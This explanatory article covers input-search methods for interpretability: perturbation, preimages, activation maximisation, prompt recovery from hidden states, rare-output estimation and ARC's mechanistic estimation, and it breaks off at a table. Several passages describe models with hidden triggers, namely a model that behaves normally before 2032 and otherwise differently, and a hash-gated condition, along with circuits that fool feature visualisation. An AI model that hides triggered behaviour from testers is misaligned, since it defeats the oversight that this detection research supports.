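# Can searching over a neural network's inputs reveal which inputs and weights matter?

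## What it means to run a network in reverse

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the entries on a loan application, combines them through layers of simple arithmetic, and produces an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. During training, an algorithm changes the adjustable numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone with access can then run the network as often as they like, but the arithmetic is far too long to read as an explanation. Researchers have therefore tried to find out what an output depends on by changing the input and observing how the output responds.

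A network is a function $f(x; w)$, where $x$ stands for the input variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$, such as numbers, pixels or words, and $w$ stands for the weights, which are learned in training and stay fixed whenever the network runs. People call both of them "parameters". Engineers who study simulations often use the word for the inputs, while *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) uses it for the weights. "Which parameters matter?" is therefore two questions, and a search over inputs directly addresses only the one about inputs, because the weights stay fixed during the search.

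A query is one run of the network on one chosen input, and the number of queries is the natural measure of how much work a method takes. A black-box method uses only the inputs and outputs of its queries, while a white-box method also uses the network's weights.

### Early experiments

The idea is older than deep learning. Around 1991, Klimasauskas's *Neural Nets Tell Why* gave programmers a way to explain a small network's decisions. The programmer raises one input variable a little and reruns the network, then lowers it a little and reruns the network again. These deliberate changes are called perturbations. Dividing the difference between the two outputs by the total change in the input shows how strongly that variable affects the output, and the programmer repeats the process for each variable. In his example, a credit-scoring network refused anyone who scored below 0.5, and one applicant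 scored 0.3. Raising the applicant's income by ten per cent lifted the score to 0.60. Cutting expenses by ten per cent lifted it only to 0.40, and owning a home instead of renting lifted it to 0.31. Low income was therefore the main reason for the refusal, at least for this applicant.

Klimasauskas warned that the numbers hold only for the current inputs, a limitation behind most of the difficulties in the subject. He noted that a small change to a variable may have no effect at those inputs but a very large effect when the other variables take different values.

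A cruder procedure is to delete an input variable, retrain the network without it and compare the accuracy. Inyang, in *Determining Input Contribution for Classification Neural Networks*, credits this brute-force elimination to a 1997 paper by Tamás Gedeon and tries a version of it on a network that predicts students' grades from 14 assessment marks. Dropping the two marks with the lowest estimated contribution raised mean accuracy over ten trials from 57.1% to 60.5%, but single trials of the full network ranged from 43% to 65%, so the gain could easily be noise. The retrained network also has new weights and may use other marks to make up for the missing ones. Its accuracy therefore shows whether the remaining marks carry enough information, not whether the original network used the deleted ones.

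*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applies the perturbation idea to large image classifiers by covering parts of a picture to see which ones the classification depends on.

### Inverting, searching and recovering weights

"Running a network in reverse" can mean three things. Inversion starts from an output and computes the input that produced it. Input search runs the network forwards on many inputs and compares the outputs to work out which input variables affect them. Weight recovery infers the network's weights from a collection of input–output pairs, which is a separate problem with its own obstacles. People who talk about running a network backwards usually picture inversion, but they want to know which inputs matter, and input search addresses that question.

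A small function whose workings are in plain view helps to show what each of these can deliver. Take $n$ on/off switches, each worth 1 when on and 0 when off, and let

$$f = x_1 + (x_2 \text{ AND } x_3) + (x_4 \text{ OR } x_5) + (x_6 \text{ XOR } x_7).$$

AND gives 1 only when both switches are on, OR gives 1 when at least one is on, and XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one is on. The other switches, $x_8$ to $x_n$, don't affect the output. In this seven-switch example, the output is a whole number from 0 to 4.

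An investigator who doesn't know the formula sees only $n$ switches and the number they produce. A correct method would find that seven switches matter, that $x_1$ acts on its own, and that the other six act in pairs, each pair by a different rule. Because we know the formula, we can easily spot a wrong answer here that we could mistake for a discovery in a real network.

### Why an output does not give back its input

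Suppose a unit in a network adds two numbers and outputs 3. The inputs might have been 1 and 2, or −5 and 8. Every point on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 3$ is a preimage of 3, meaning an input for which the function outputs 3. No amount of computing power can identify the original pair from the sum, because the sum does not contain that information. Any layer that computes fewer sums than it has inputs loses information in this way.

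Many networks then discard more information with a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive numbers through and replaces all others with zero. An output of 5 can only have come from 5, but by the formula in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022), an output of 0 could have come from zero or any negative number. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018) treats this loss as a useful and efficient way for a network to give the same response to different inputs. That seems right, since a classifier should map many different photographs to the single answer "cat."

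*The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) gives an algorithm that computes the whole set of preimages for networks built from weighted sums and functions like ReLU. The algorithm starts from a region of outputs, such as all those in which class 2 wins, and works backwards layer by layer. Weighted sums are easy to handle. A ReLU layer can break the set into pieces, one for each pattern of active and inactive units, so a layer of $k$ units can produce as many as $2^k$ pieces. The algorithm also requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the network's architecture and weights.

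In the seven-switch example, the whole set of inputs that give an output of 4 would show which switches matter. Every input in the set has $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ on, at least one of $x_4$ and $x_5$ on, and exactly one of $x_6$ and $x_7$ on, while all other switches are free to be on or off. With 20 switches, 49,152 settings give 4. A single one of these settings doesn't show which switches matter, because the thirteen idle switches are each on or off, just like the seven that affect the output.

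### Synthesising an input that produces a chosen output

A single member of the set is what the best-known white-box technique finds. Erhan and colleagues called it activation maximisation. Choose a unit somewhere in the network and start from an image of random pixels. Compute the gradient, which is the direction in pixel space that raises the unit's activation $a$ fastest, take a small step of size $\epsilon$ in that direction, and repeat:

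$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(w, x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that activation maximisation is close to training with the roles of the weights and the input exchanged. Training follows gradients to change the weights, while activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and follows gradients to change the input.

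Erhan and colleagues ran the procedure from nine random starts per unit, on networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Later work suggests that a unit can still have more than one preferred input. Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit in an image classifier that responded to both human faces and lions' faces. In *Diverse feature visualizations*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) searched for batches of images that all strongly activate one unit while differing from each other as much as possible. Agreement among random starts shows where gradient ascent tends to end up, but other inputs may also activate the unit strongly.

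The search can also produce an image that people don't recognise as anything. Nguyen and colleagues show one that a classifier labels "bell pepper" but that a person sees as high-frequency noise. Researchers therefore penalise unnatural images during the search, or search only among images that a separate network can generate. The images improve a great deal, but some of what makes them recognisable comes from the added constraint rather than the network under study.

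*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) claims that optimisation separates the things that cause a behaviour from those that merely correlate with the causes. This is partly right. When a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch is responsible, whereas a synthesised image acquires a beak mostly because beaks raise the activation. But the synthesised image is evidence of what would produce a strong response, and the applicant who was refused a loan wants to know what actually produced the response to their application. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) treated these as separate problems, with one technique that generates an artificial image representative of a class and another that marks the areas of a given image that count towards the class.

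The image that activation maximisation produces for a unit can be unrelated to what the unit responds to in ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit to an image classifier so that a unit still responded to, say, feathers in photographs, while activation maximisation on the same unit produced an image of a doughnut. The circuit detects whether an input is a photograph or a synthetic image and switches between two pathways accordingly. Doing this to every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

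That requires someone to tamper with the network, so they also examined an unaltered one. Through the first two thirds of its layers, the activations for a synthesised image of a class differed from those for real photographs of that class about as much as the activations for photographs of something else did. They also proved that, even if one knows exactly where a network's output is highest and lowest, and both values, no method of predicting the output elsewhere can guarantee, for networks in general, a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint between those two values. A particular trained network may be more predictable than this, but someone would have to show that separately.

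We learn even less from the fact that a preimage exists. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that several building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective, meaning that some input produces each possible output. They are concerned with safety, because the possible outputs include harmful ones. If every output has such an input, finding one for a particular output does not by itself show what drives the network in ordinary use.

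### Recovering prompts from language models

A recent theorem seems to contradict all this. A language model reads its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and it uses the last hidden state to predict the next token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that for standard models, with probability one, no two different prompts produce the same last hidden state.

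There is no contradiction, because the theorem concerns hidden states, not answers. Many prompts that end by demanding a yes or a no will get the same "yes", as a blog commentary also titled *Language models are injective and hence invertible* observes, so the answer alone cannot identify the prompt. The theorem also concerns a finite set of token sequences. Mapping a finite set into a space of thousands of continuous dimensions without a collision is much easier than recovering arbitrary numbers from their sum.

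The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, an extreme form of smoothness, because the network's standard components are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and the paper shows that gradient descent does not move them into it.

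This argument doesn't cover ReLU or rounding numbers to a few bits, because neither is smooth enough. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions across 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. They also found none after rounding the weights of several models to 4 bits. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the activations instead, and found no collisions at 8 bits and a small number at 4.

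Nikolaou and colleagues also recover the prompts. A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so their algorithm works from left to right, trying candidates for the next token until one reproduces the recorded hidden state. On the small version of GPT-2, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, finish a continuous search before committing to a token. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with their baseline settings, and 97.5% with a longer search and a wider list of candidates. Both algorithms guess an input, run the model forwards and compare the result with the recorded hidden states, so neither literally runs the network backwards. Both also need the weights and the hidden states at every position, which an ordinary user never sees.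 Nikolaou and colleagues note that existing methods usually reconstruct prompts only approximately from outputs alone.

None of this ranks the tokens by importance. A hidden state that gives back every token gives back the irrelevant ones along with the decisive ones. One can build the same situation into the seven-switch example by adding a tiny code for the whole panel to the output:

$$f + 0.001 \times \left( \frac{x_1}{2} + \frac{x_2}{4} + \dots + \frac{x_n}{2^n} \right).$$

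Every setting now gives a different output, so anyone who can read the output precisely enough can work out the position of all $n$ switches. Yet $x_8$ changes the output by only about four millionths. The collision tests on language models similarly count two hidden states as distinct if they are more than a millionth apart. An input can therefore leave a detectable trace without making a difference large enough to matter.

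### What it takes for an input variable to matter

"Matters" has several meanings, and methods whose results seem to conflict are often measuring different ones. One distinction is between local claims, which concern the output for one input (such as the credit score a network gives one applicant), and global claims, which concern behaviour over a whole distribution of inputs (such as all applicants).

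When every switch in the seven-switch example is on, the output is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. Turning off $x_4$ alone doesn't change the output, because $x_5$ is still on, so $x_4$ has no local effect on its own at this setting. But if a fair coin flip sets each switch, $x_5$ is off half the time, and $x_4$ then determines the OR term, so $x_4$ matters globally.

The other distinction is between necessary and sufficient. An input variable is necessary for an output if changing it alone changes the output. With every switch on, $x_2$ is necessary, since turning it off makes the AND false and lowers the output from 3 to 2. A set of input variables is sufficient if holding it fixed keeps the output the same, whatever values the other variables take. The smallest sufficient sets here consist of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_6$, $x_7$ and one of $x_4$ and $x_5$. So $x_4$ belongs to a smallest sufficient set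 without being necessary, and a method that looks only for necessary switches will miss it.

Necessity and sufficiency also have global versions. Each of the first seven switches is necessary at some setting, and only all seven together are sufficient at every setting.

Checking that the output stays the same whatever the other inputs do takes a lot of computation, so investigators often test only one replacement. They choose a mask, which specifies the input variables to keep, and replace the rest with a baseline value such as zero, an average or a blank token. This shortcut can change the answer. For example, if we keep $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ on and set every other switch to the baseline value "off", the output is still 3, because XOR gives 0 when both its switches are off, just as it does when both are on. Four switches now appear to be enough, although the full definition requires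 six.

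## Why the search is hard to start

To confirm that a set of switches is sufficient, an investigator has to try every setting of the others, and each extra switch doubles the number of settings. The number of masks also doubles with each extra variable, so $n$ variables allow $2^n$ masks. A computer running 1,000 queries a second can try all 1,048,576 masks for 20 variables in under 18 minutes. For 50 variables there are about $10^{15}$ masks, and the same computer would need about 36,000 years. A computer a million times faster would finish in 13 days, but with 20 more variables it would need about 37,000 years.

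Fifty variables is very few for a real network. A 28-by-28-pixel image, a common size for handwritten digits, has 784 variables, one per pixel. Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are $2^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{236}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts.

### The curse of dimensionality

Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. In June 2022 Chris Olah argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that every approach to interpreting neural networks must overcome it. People usually ask how a network can learn a function over such a large space without an exponential amount of data. Olah pointed out that it is just as puzzling how people could understand that function, because nobody has an exponential amount of time to examine it.

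He described two ways around the problem. One is to study toy networks with so few inputs that a person can understand them completely. The other is to study only the neighbourhood of a single input, as saliency maps roughly do when they mark the pixels that most influence one output. Klimasauskas's credit-scoring method is local in the same way.

Olah favours reading the weights. A programmer who reverse-engineers software doesn't run it on every possible input, because the code is a much shorter description of the same behaviour. Similarly, the formula for the seven-switch example fits on one line, but a table of its values for 50 switches would have about $10^{15}$ rows. Weights are also a finite description, but a large language model has hundreds of billions of them, and Olah expects reading them to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large computer program.

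Olah says he was once quite invested in understanding networks only on realistic inputs, but that these still vary in a huge number of ways. Almost none of the $10^{236}$ pictures will ever occur, yet an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side and leave it just as realistic. This seems right to me as a matter of counting, since fifty independent yes-or-no details of a scene already give about $10^{15}$ scenes.

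The objection still matters for choosing probes, because a network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones.

### Where random probes land

Suppose coin flips set every pixel in two black-and-white pictures of $n$ pixels each. The pictures will differ at about $n/2$ pixels, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. For 784 pixels, the average is 392 differences and the standard deviation is 14, so nearly every pair differs at between 350 and 434 pixels. With a million pixels, the standard deviation is only 0.1% of the average number of differences. Mathematicians call this clustering around the average the concentration of distances.

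The same calculation applies when one of the two pictures is real, so a random picture is almost never close to any particular photograph or drawing. The probability that it matches a given handwritten digit at 90% of its 784 pixels is below one in $10^{120}$.

Random pictures also lack the regularities of real ones. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness in a photograph but are unrelated in a random picture, so it looks like television static. Twenty random tokens read as gibberish for much the same reason. The network was not trained on static, so its output on static may reveal little about how it handles digits. Geirhos and colleagues' experiments with synthesised images reinforce this worry. Researchers therefore tend to perturb real inputs or draw probes from a distribution that resembles real data.

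With a suitable distribution, we can answer some questions by sampling, however large the space is. Suppose we want to know how often a classifier outputs "cat". If we test it on $N$ random pictures, the standard error of our estimate is at most $0.5/\sqrt{N}$, or half a percentage point for 10,000 pictures, whether each has 784 pixels or a million. Opinion polls can survey a large country with a small sample for the same reason. The curse of dimensionality is much more serious when we want to find the exact inputs that produce a behaviour, or to know whether a rare behaviour ever occurs.

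Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, explain that if a behaviour's probability is far below $1/N$, then $N$ random samples will almost always contain no example of it. The estimated probability will then be zero, whether the true value is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

### No signal before the first success

Suppose a network behaves normally unless 40 particular switches are all on. A random input turns them all on with probability $2^{-40}$, about one in 1.1 trillion, so at 1,000 queries a second the first success takes about 35 years on average. A single ReLU unit can implement this condition by adding up the 40 switches and subtracting 39, so that it outputs 1 when all of them are on and 0 otherwise.

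The ReLU unit outputs 0 whether none or 39 of the 40 switches are on, so early probes give no hint of progress. If the output instead rose by one for each correct switch, the odds would matter less, because the investigator could flip one switch at a time and identify all 40 after $n + 1$ queries. Gradients don't help either, because a random setting has about 20 of the 40 switches on, which puts the sum around −19, and a small change to any switch leaves the output at exactly zero.

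Once the investigator has one input that triggers the behaviour, the rest of the search is easy. They can flip each of the $n$ switches in turn, and the behaviour will disappear for exactly the 40 that matter. Finding that first input takes about a trillion queries, and identifying the switches takes only $n$ more. Someone with white-box access could skip the search by reading the unit's weights, which are 1 on each of the 40 switches and 0 on all the others. A trained network may spread the same condition over many units, which would make it much harder to read from the weights.

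### Parity

A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of its $k$ switches are on and 0 when an even number are. XOR is the parity of two switches. Suppose an investigator fixes some of the switches and averages the output over random settings of the rest. If at least one switch remains random, the number of switches that are on is equally likely to be odd or even, so the average is exactly ½. Fixing as many as $k - 1$ switches therefore leaves the average unchanged.

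In the seven-switch example, the average output over random settings is 2. Fixing $x_1$ on raises it to 2.5, and fixing $x_2$ or $x_4$ on raises it to 2.25. Fixing $x_6$ on leaves it at 2, just as fixing the idle switch $x_8$ does. Someone who ranked the switches by their separate effects on the average would dismiss $x_6$ and $x_7$ as irrelevant. Fixing both on lowers the average to 1.5, but an investigator would only see this by testing that pair. A panel of 1,000 switches has 499,500 pairs, about 41 billion sets of four and about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten, so a search through combinations needs an assumption such as sparsity to be feasible.

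Parity is this hard only for methods that use averages. If the investigator flips one of the $k$ switches and holds everything else fixed, the output changes every time, so $n + 1$ queries reveal all $k$. With the 40-switch condition, single flips almost never change the output. Averages do change, because fixing one of the 40 switches on doubles the probability of the behaviour, but only from one in 1.1 trillion to one in 550 billion, which is far too small a difference to measure. A network could also contain a parity that affects the output only when 40 other switches are on, and then neither single flips nor averages would give an early signal.

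### Conditions that are easy to compute and infeasible to find

Reading the weights of the ReLU unit immediately reveals which inputs trigger it. Hash functions show that this isn't always so. A hash function scrambles an input of any length into a short string of bits. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits. A computer can calculate the hash of an input almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a chosen hash, and guessing would take about $10^{77}$ attempts. (Complexity theory studies such gaps between checking an answer and finding one.)

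A network could in principle compute the hash of its input and misbehave only when the hash equals a stored value. An investigator might then fully understand the condition from the weights and still be unable to produce an input that meets it.

We can still easily estimate how often the condition holds. Wu and Hilton point out that we can treat the output of SHA-256 as random, which gives each particular hash a probability of about $2^{-256}$. Understanding how a function works can therefore let us estimate the probability of an output even when we can't find an input that produces it.

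Hilton (2025) imagines a less artificial case in *Low probability estimation*, where a model infers the current year from the documents in its input, behaves normally if the year is before 2032, and otherwise does something completely different. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but other details, such as the name of the president, might reveal that it is a test. Hilton suggests randomising those details. The tester then needs only a distribution that includes some convincing inputs and a way to estimate how often the behaviour occurs across it, even if no sampled input triggers it.

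### Replacing samples with structure

Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that hopes to make such estimates from the internal structure of a network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold, each of which is met by one random input in a million. If the conditions are independent, one input in $10^{18}$ meets all three, so random sampling needs about $10^{18}$ queries to find one. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply them. At 1,000 queries a second, that takes 50 minutes instead of about 32 million years.

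Three million samples is a bare minimum. A million samples will miss a one-in-a-million event 37% of the time, so there is a 75% chance that at least one of the three conditions never appears and the product comes out as zero. Ten times as many samples would largely fix this and would still be a tiny fraction of $10^{18}$.

The assumption of independence matters much more. If the three conditions held for exactly the same inputs, their joint probability would be one in a million, and multiplying their individual probabilities would underestimate it by a factor of $10^{12}$. Evidence for independence has to come from the network's structure, because nobody can check it by waiting for the three conditions to coincide.

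The calculation yields only a probability, but the same structure can also help identify which input variables matter. If each condition depends on different input variables, an investigator can, for each condition, find an input that satisfies it, then combine the relevant parts of those inputs. This produces a catastrophic input without searching for the full combination.

### Estimating rare outputs in language models

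Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs on small language models with one, two and four layers. They specified a distribution of inputs, such as random English words weighted by frequency, and asked how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could then use only 65,536 queries, so plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

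Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common, and then correct for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of an input and $q(x)$ is its new probability, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{rare output}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{rare output}]\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the rare output occurs and 0 otherwise. An input that has become 1,000 times more likely therefore counts as a thousandth of a success.

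Both methods choose $q$ by following the gradient of the target token's score. The model computes a score for every token and outputs the token with the highest score. The target's score can rise well before it becomes the highest, so it can show progress while the output stays the same. One method adjusts the probabilities at each position in the prompt separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time, so it can exploit interactions between tokens, such as a score that is high only when the last two tokens match.

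Another method estimates the probability of the target token without searching for an input that triggers it. It records the model's final activations for the sampled inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

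Both forms of importance sampling did better than recombination, which did better than plain sampling. Adjusting positions separately worked best on the smaller models, and the random walk worked best on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are more likely to have complex behaviour that arises from interactions between tokens.

A follow-up casts some doubt on this success for input search. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest tokens, so it estimates their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined at zero, so they had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would not be available in practice.

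Parulekar and Liu propose breaking a rare event into a series of more likely steps. Their algorithm starts with a population of activations and discards those furthest from producing the target token. It replaces them with randomly altered copies of the survivors, then repeats the process, raising the threshold for survival each time, until the activations produce the target token. The product of the survival rates gives the event's probability. If each of thirty steps kept half the population, the probability would be about one in a billion.

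When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the splitting algorithm beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. The splitting algorithm also relies on an approximate model of which activations are typical, and errors in that model led to some of its worst underestimates, according to the paper. Because the algorithm searches among activations, it estimates a probability without finding a prompt that produces the output. It also needs a score that improves gradually, which a condition based on a hash would not provide.

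### The matching sampling principle

ARC's broader conjecture is that knowledge of a network's structure should always allow an estimate at least as good as one from random sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. Let the network be $f(c, x; w)$, where $w$ is the weights, $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a "context" that determines which question is being asked. For each architecture, there should be an estimator $G$ that works for every choice of weights, given a suitable explanation $\pi$ of their structure. The explanation can be at most proportional in length to the weights. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator should take no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and its error should satisfy

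$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\big(G(w, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[f(c, x; w)]\big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2 \, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[f(c, x; w)]\right].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. The context prevents a form of cheating in which the explanation contains the average output and the estimator just returns it.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not formally defined. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a mechanistic estimator as one that never assumes unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a simple analysis of a function on $n$ bits predicts an average output of 0, but the function outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, because the analysis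 provides no structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave the same way.

This strictness guards against models like Hilton's, which would pass every test before 2032 and so make an estimate based on those tests badly wrong. It seems perverse if the function really does always output 1, but ARC answers that there would then be a short explanation of why, which the estimator could use to reach 1.

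In another of ARC's examples, only 10 of a function's 100 input bits affect its output, and the function outputs 1 on 49% of the settings of those ten. An explanation that identifies the ten bits lets the estimator get the exact average by checking 1,024 settings instead of $2^{100}$ inputs. The principle is only that such an explanation exists. A more practical version is that a second algorithm can construct the explanation during training, in time at most proportional to the training time.

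Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the conjecture is bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

### Results so far

The strongest results are for untrained networks. Wu and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. These networks alternate weighted sums with simple functions such as ReLU. The algorithm starts with a description of the input distribution and computes an approximate description of the activations layer by layer, without running the network on any input. The description consists of cumulants, which include means, variances and covariances, as well as statistics that measure how groups of three or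 more activations depart from a Gaussian distribution.

For a network with $n$ inputs and $n$ units in each layer, random sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of about $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ if the depth is fixed, the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough. The proof covers networks that use polynomial functions in place of ReLU, but they also tested the algorithm with ReLU. At a width of 256, it outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version of the algorithm did worse than sampling.

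The algorithm does especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, it estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried the approach on other random problems. According to *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, ARC's methods roughly match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors, when estimating how many solutions a random logical formula has or how much space several random half-spaces share. They are further behind on the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of a very large number of products.

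Deep networks remain difficult even when their weights are random. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center launched a public contest to find better algorithms for them, starting with networks of eight hidden layers and with at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* also says that good white-box estimates for trained networks are hard to design even when the networks are tiny.

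Parity helps explain why training makes such a difference. The algorithm for random networks saves time by ignoring most relationships among large groups of activations, which are usually negligible when the weights are random. In a parity function of $k$ random switches, the only relationship is among all $k$ switches and the output, and any smaller group looks independent. An algorithm that tracks only small groups would miss it. Training can make relationships among particular large groups important, and ARC expects its estimator to need advice about which ones to track.

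Nobody yet knows how to supply that advice in general. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that it has spent very little time on realistic input distributions, which are available only as collections of examples. Analyzing the finished weights also has limits. Most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. White-box access to a network obfuscated this way would offer no practical advantage, so ARC plans to record the structure as training creates it.

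## Changing one input at a time

The searches that need trillions of queries look for combinations. An investigator who starts from one real input and changes its variables singly needs far fewer. They run the network on the original input and record the output. They then replace one variable with a baseline value, run the network again, record the difference, put the variable back and move on to the next. If $x^{(i)}$ is the input with only variable $i$ replaced, the variable's score is

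$$d_i = f(x) - f(x^{(i)}).$$

Searching over $n$ variables takes $n + 1$ queries, one for the original input and one for each variable. A 28-by-28-pixel digit therefore needs 785 queries, which take less than a second at 1,000 queries a second. Researchers call this method leave-one-out, and it tests whether each variable is locally necessary.

### Covering parts of a picture

Replacing a single pixel of a photograph seldom changes its classification, because the neighbouring pixels show almost the same thing. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* therefore uses a technique called occlusion, sliding a grey square across the picture and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the classifier predicts "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" when the square hides the dog's face and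 not the ball.

In a photograph of a car, the classifier is most sensitive to the wheel, although the strongest feature in its fifth layer responds to the text on the car. So a part of the network can respond strongly to something that has little effect on the output.

The investigator has to choose the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels across and recommends 35 as a compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. That recommendation is based on how the maps look, and it doesn't establish which size best reveals what the network uses. A small square may leave enough of a face visible for the network to classify the picture the same way, while a large one hides the face and whatever is next to it. On a picture 224 pixels wide and high, a 35-pixel square that moves five pixels at a time has 1,444 positions, so the map takes 1,445 queries, including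 one for the unaltered picture.

Covering some regions raises the class's score. *Grad-CAM* suggests that these regions may contain evidence for a competing class, such as a dog in the same picture as the cat.

### Leaving out words and passages

Leave-one-out also works on text. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from film reviews and scored each word by the relative drop in the log-probability of the correct label. "Masterpiece" and "dreadful" had some of the largest effects. Other words had negative scores, meaning the network did better without them. One was "bonehead" in a sentence praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The network apparently treated the word as an insult, and the negative score helps locate that mistake.

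With large language models, the units are usually sentences or passages. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, study a model that answers a question $Q$ using a collection of passages $C$. If $R$ is the model's response, the score of passage $s_i$ is

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}).$$

This method measures how much less likely the same response becomes without a given passage. The model has to process the text again for each measurement, but it doesn't have to generate a new response. Testing every sentence in a 500-sentence document takes 501 queries, one with the full document and 500 with a single sentence removed.

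AttriBoT makes this faster in several ways. The model reads from left to right, so deleting a sentence doesn't affect its computations for the text before that sentence. Reusing those computations saves about half the work. The investigator can also remove whole paragraphs first. If the 500 sentences form 50 paragraphs, they might pick the five whose removal has the largest effects and test single sentences only within those. By the paper's formula for computation, this takes about a ninth of the work. A smaller model from the same family can also stand in for the large one. Combinations of these methods ran more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out, and computing the scores took a thirtieth of the time the model needed to generate its response.

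Liu and colleagues judged these shortcuts by how well they reproduced the large model's leave-one-out scores. A good result therefore shows that the shortcuts approximate those scores, including any errors in them.

### Inputs that can replace each other

The seven-switch example shows the most serious of these mistakes. The output is 3 with every switch on and 0 with every switch off. An investigator can start with all the switches on and turn off one at a time, or start with them all off and turn on one at a time.

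| Switch | Output lost by turning it off, all others on | Output gained by turning it on, all others off |
|---|---:|---:|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$, $x_3$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_4$, $x_5$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_6$, $x_7$ | −1 | 1 |
| $x_8$ to $x_n$ | 0 | 0 |

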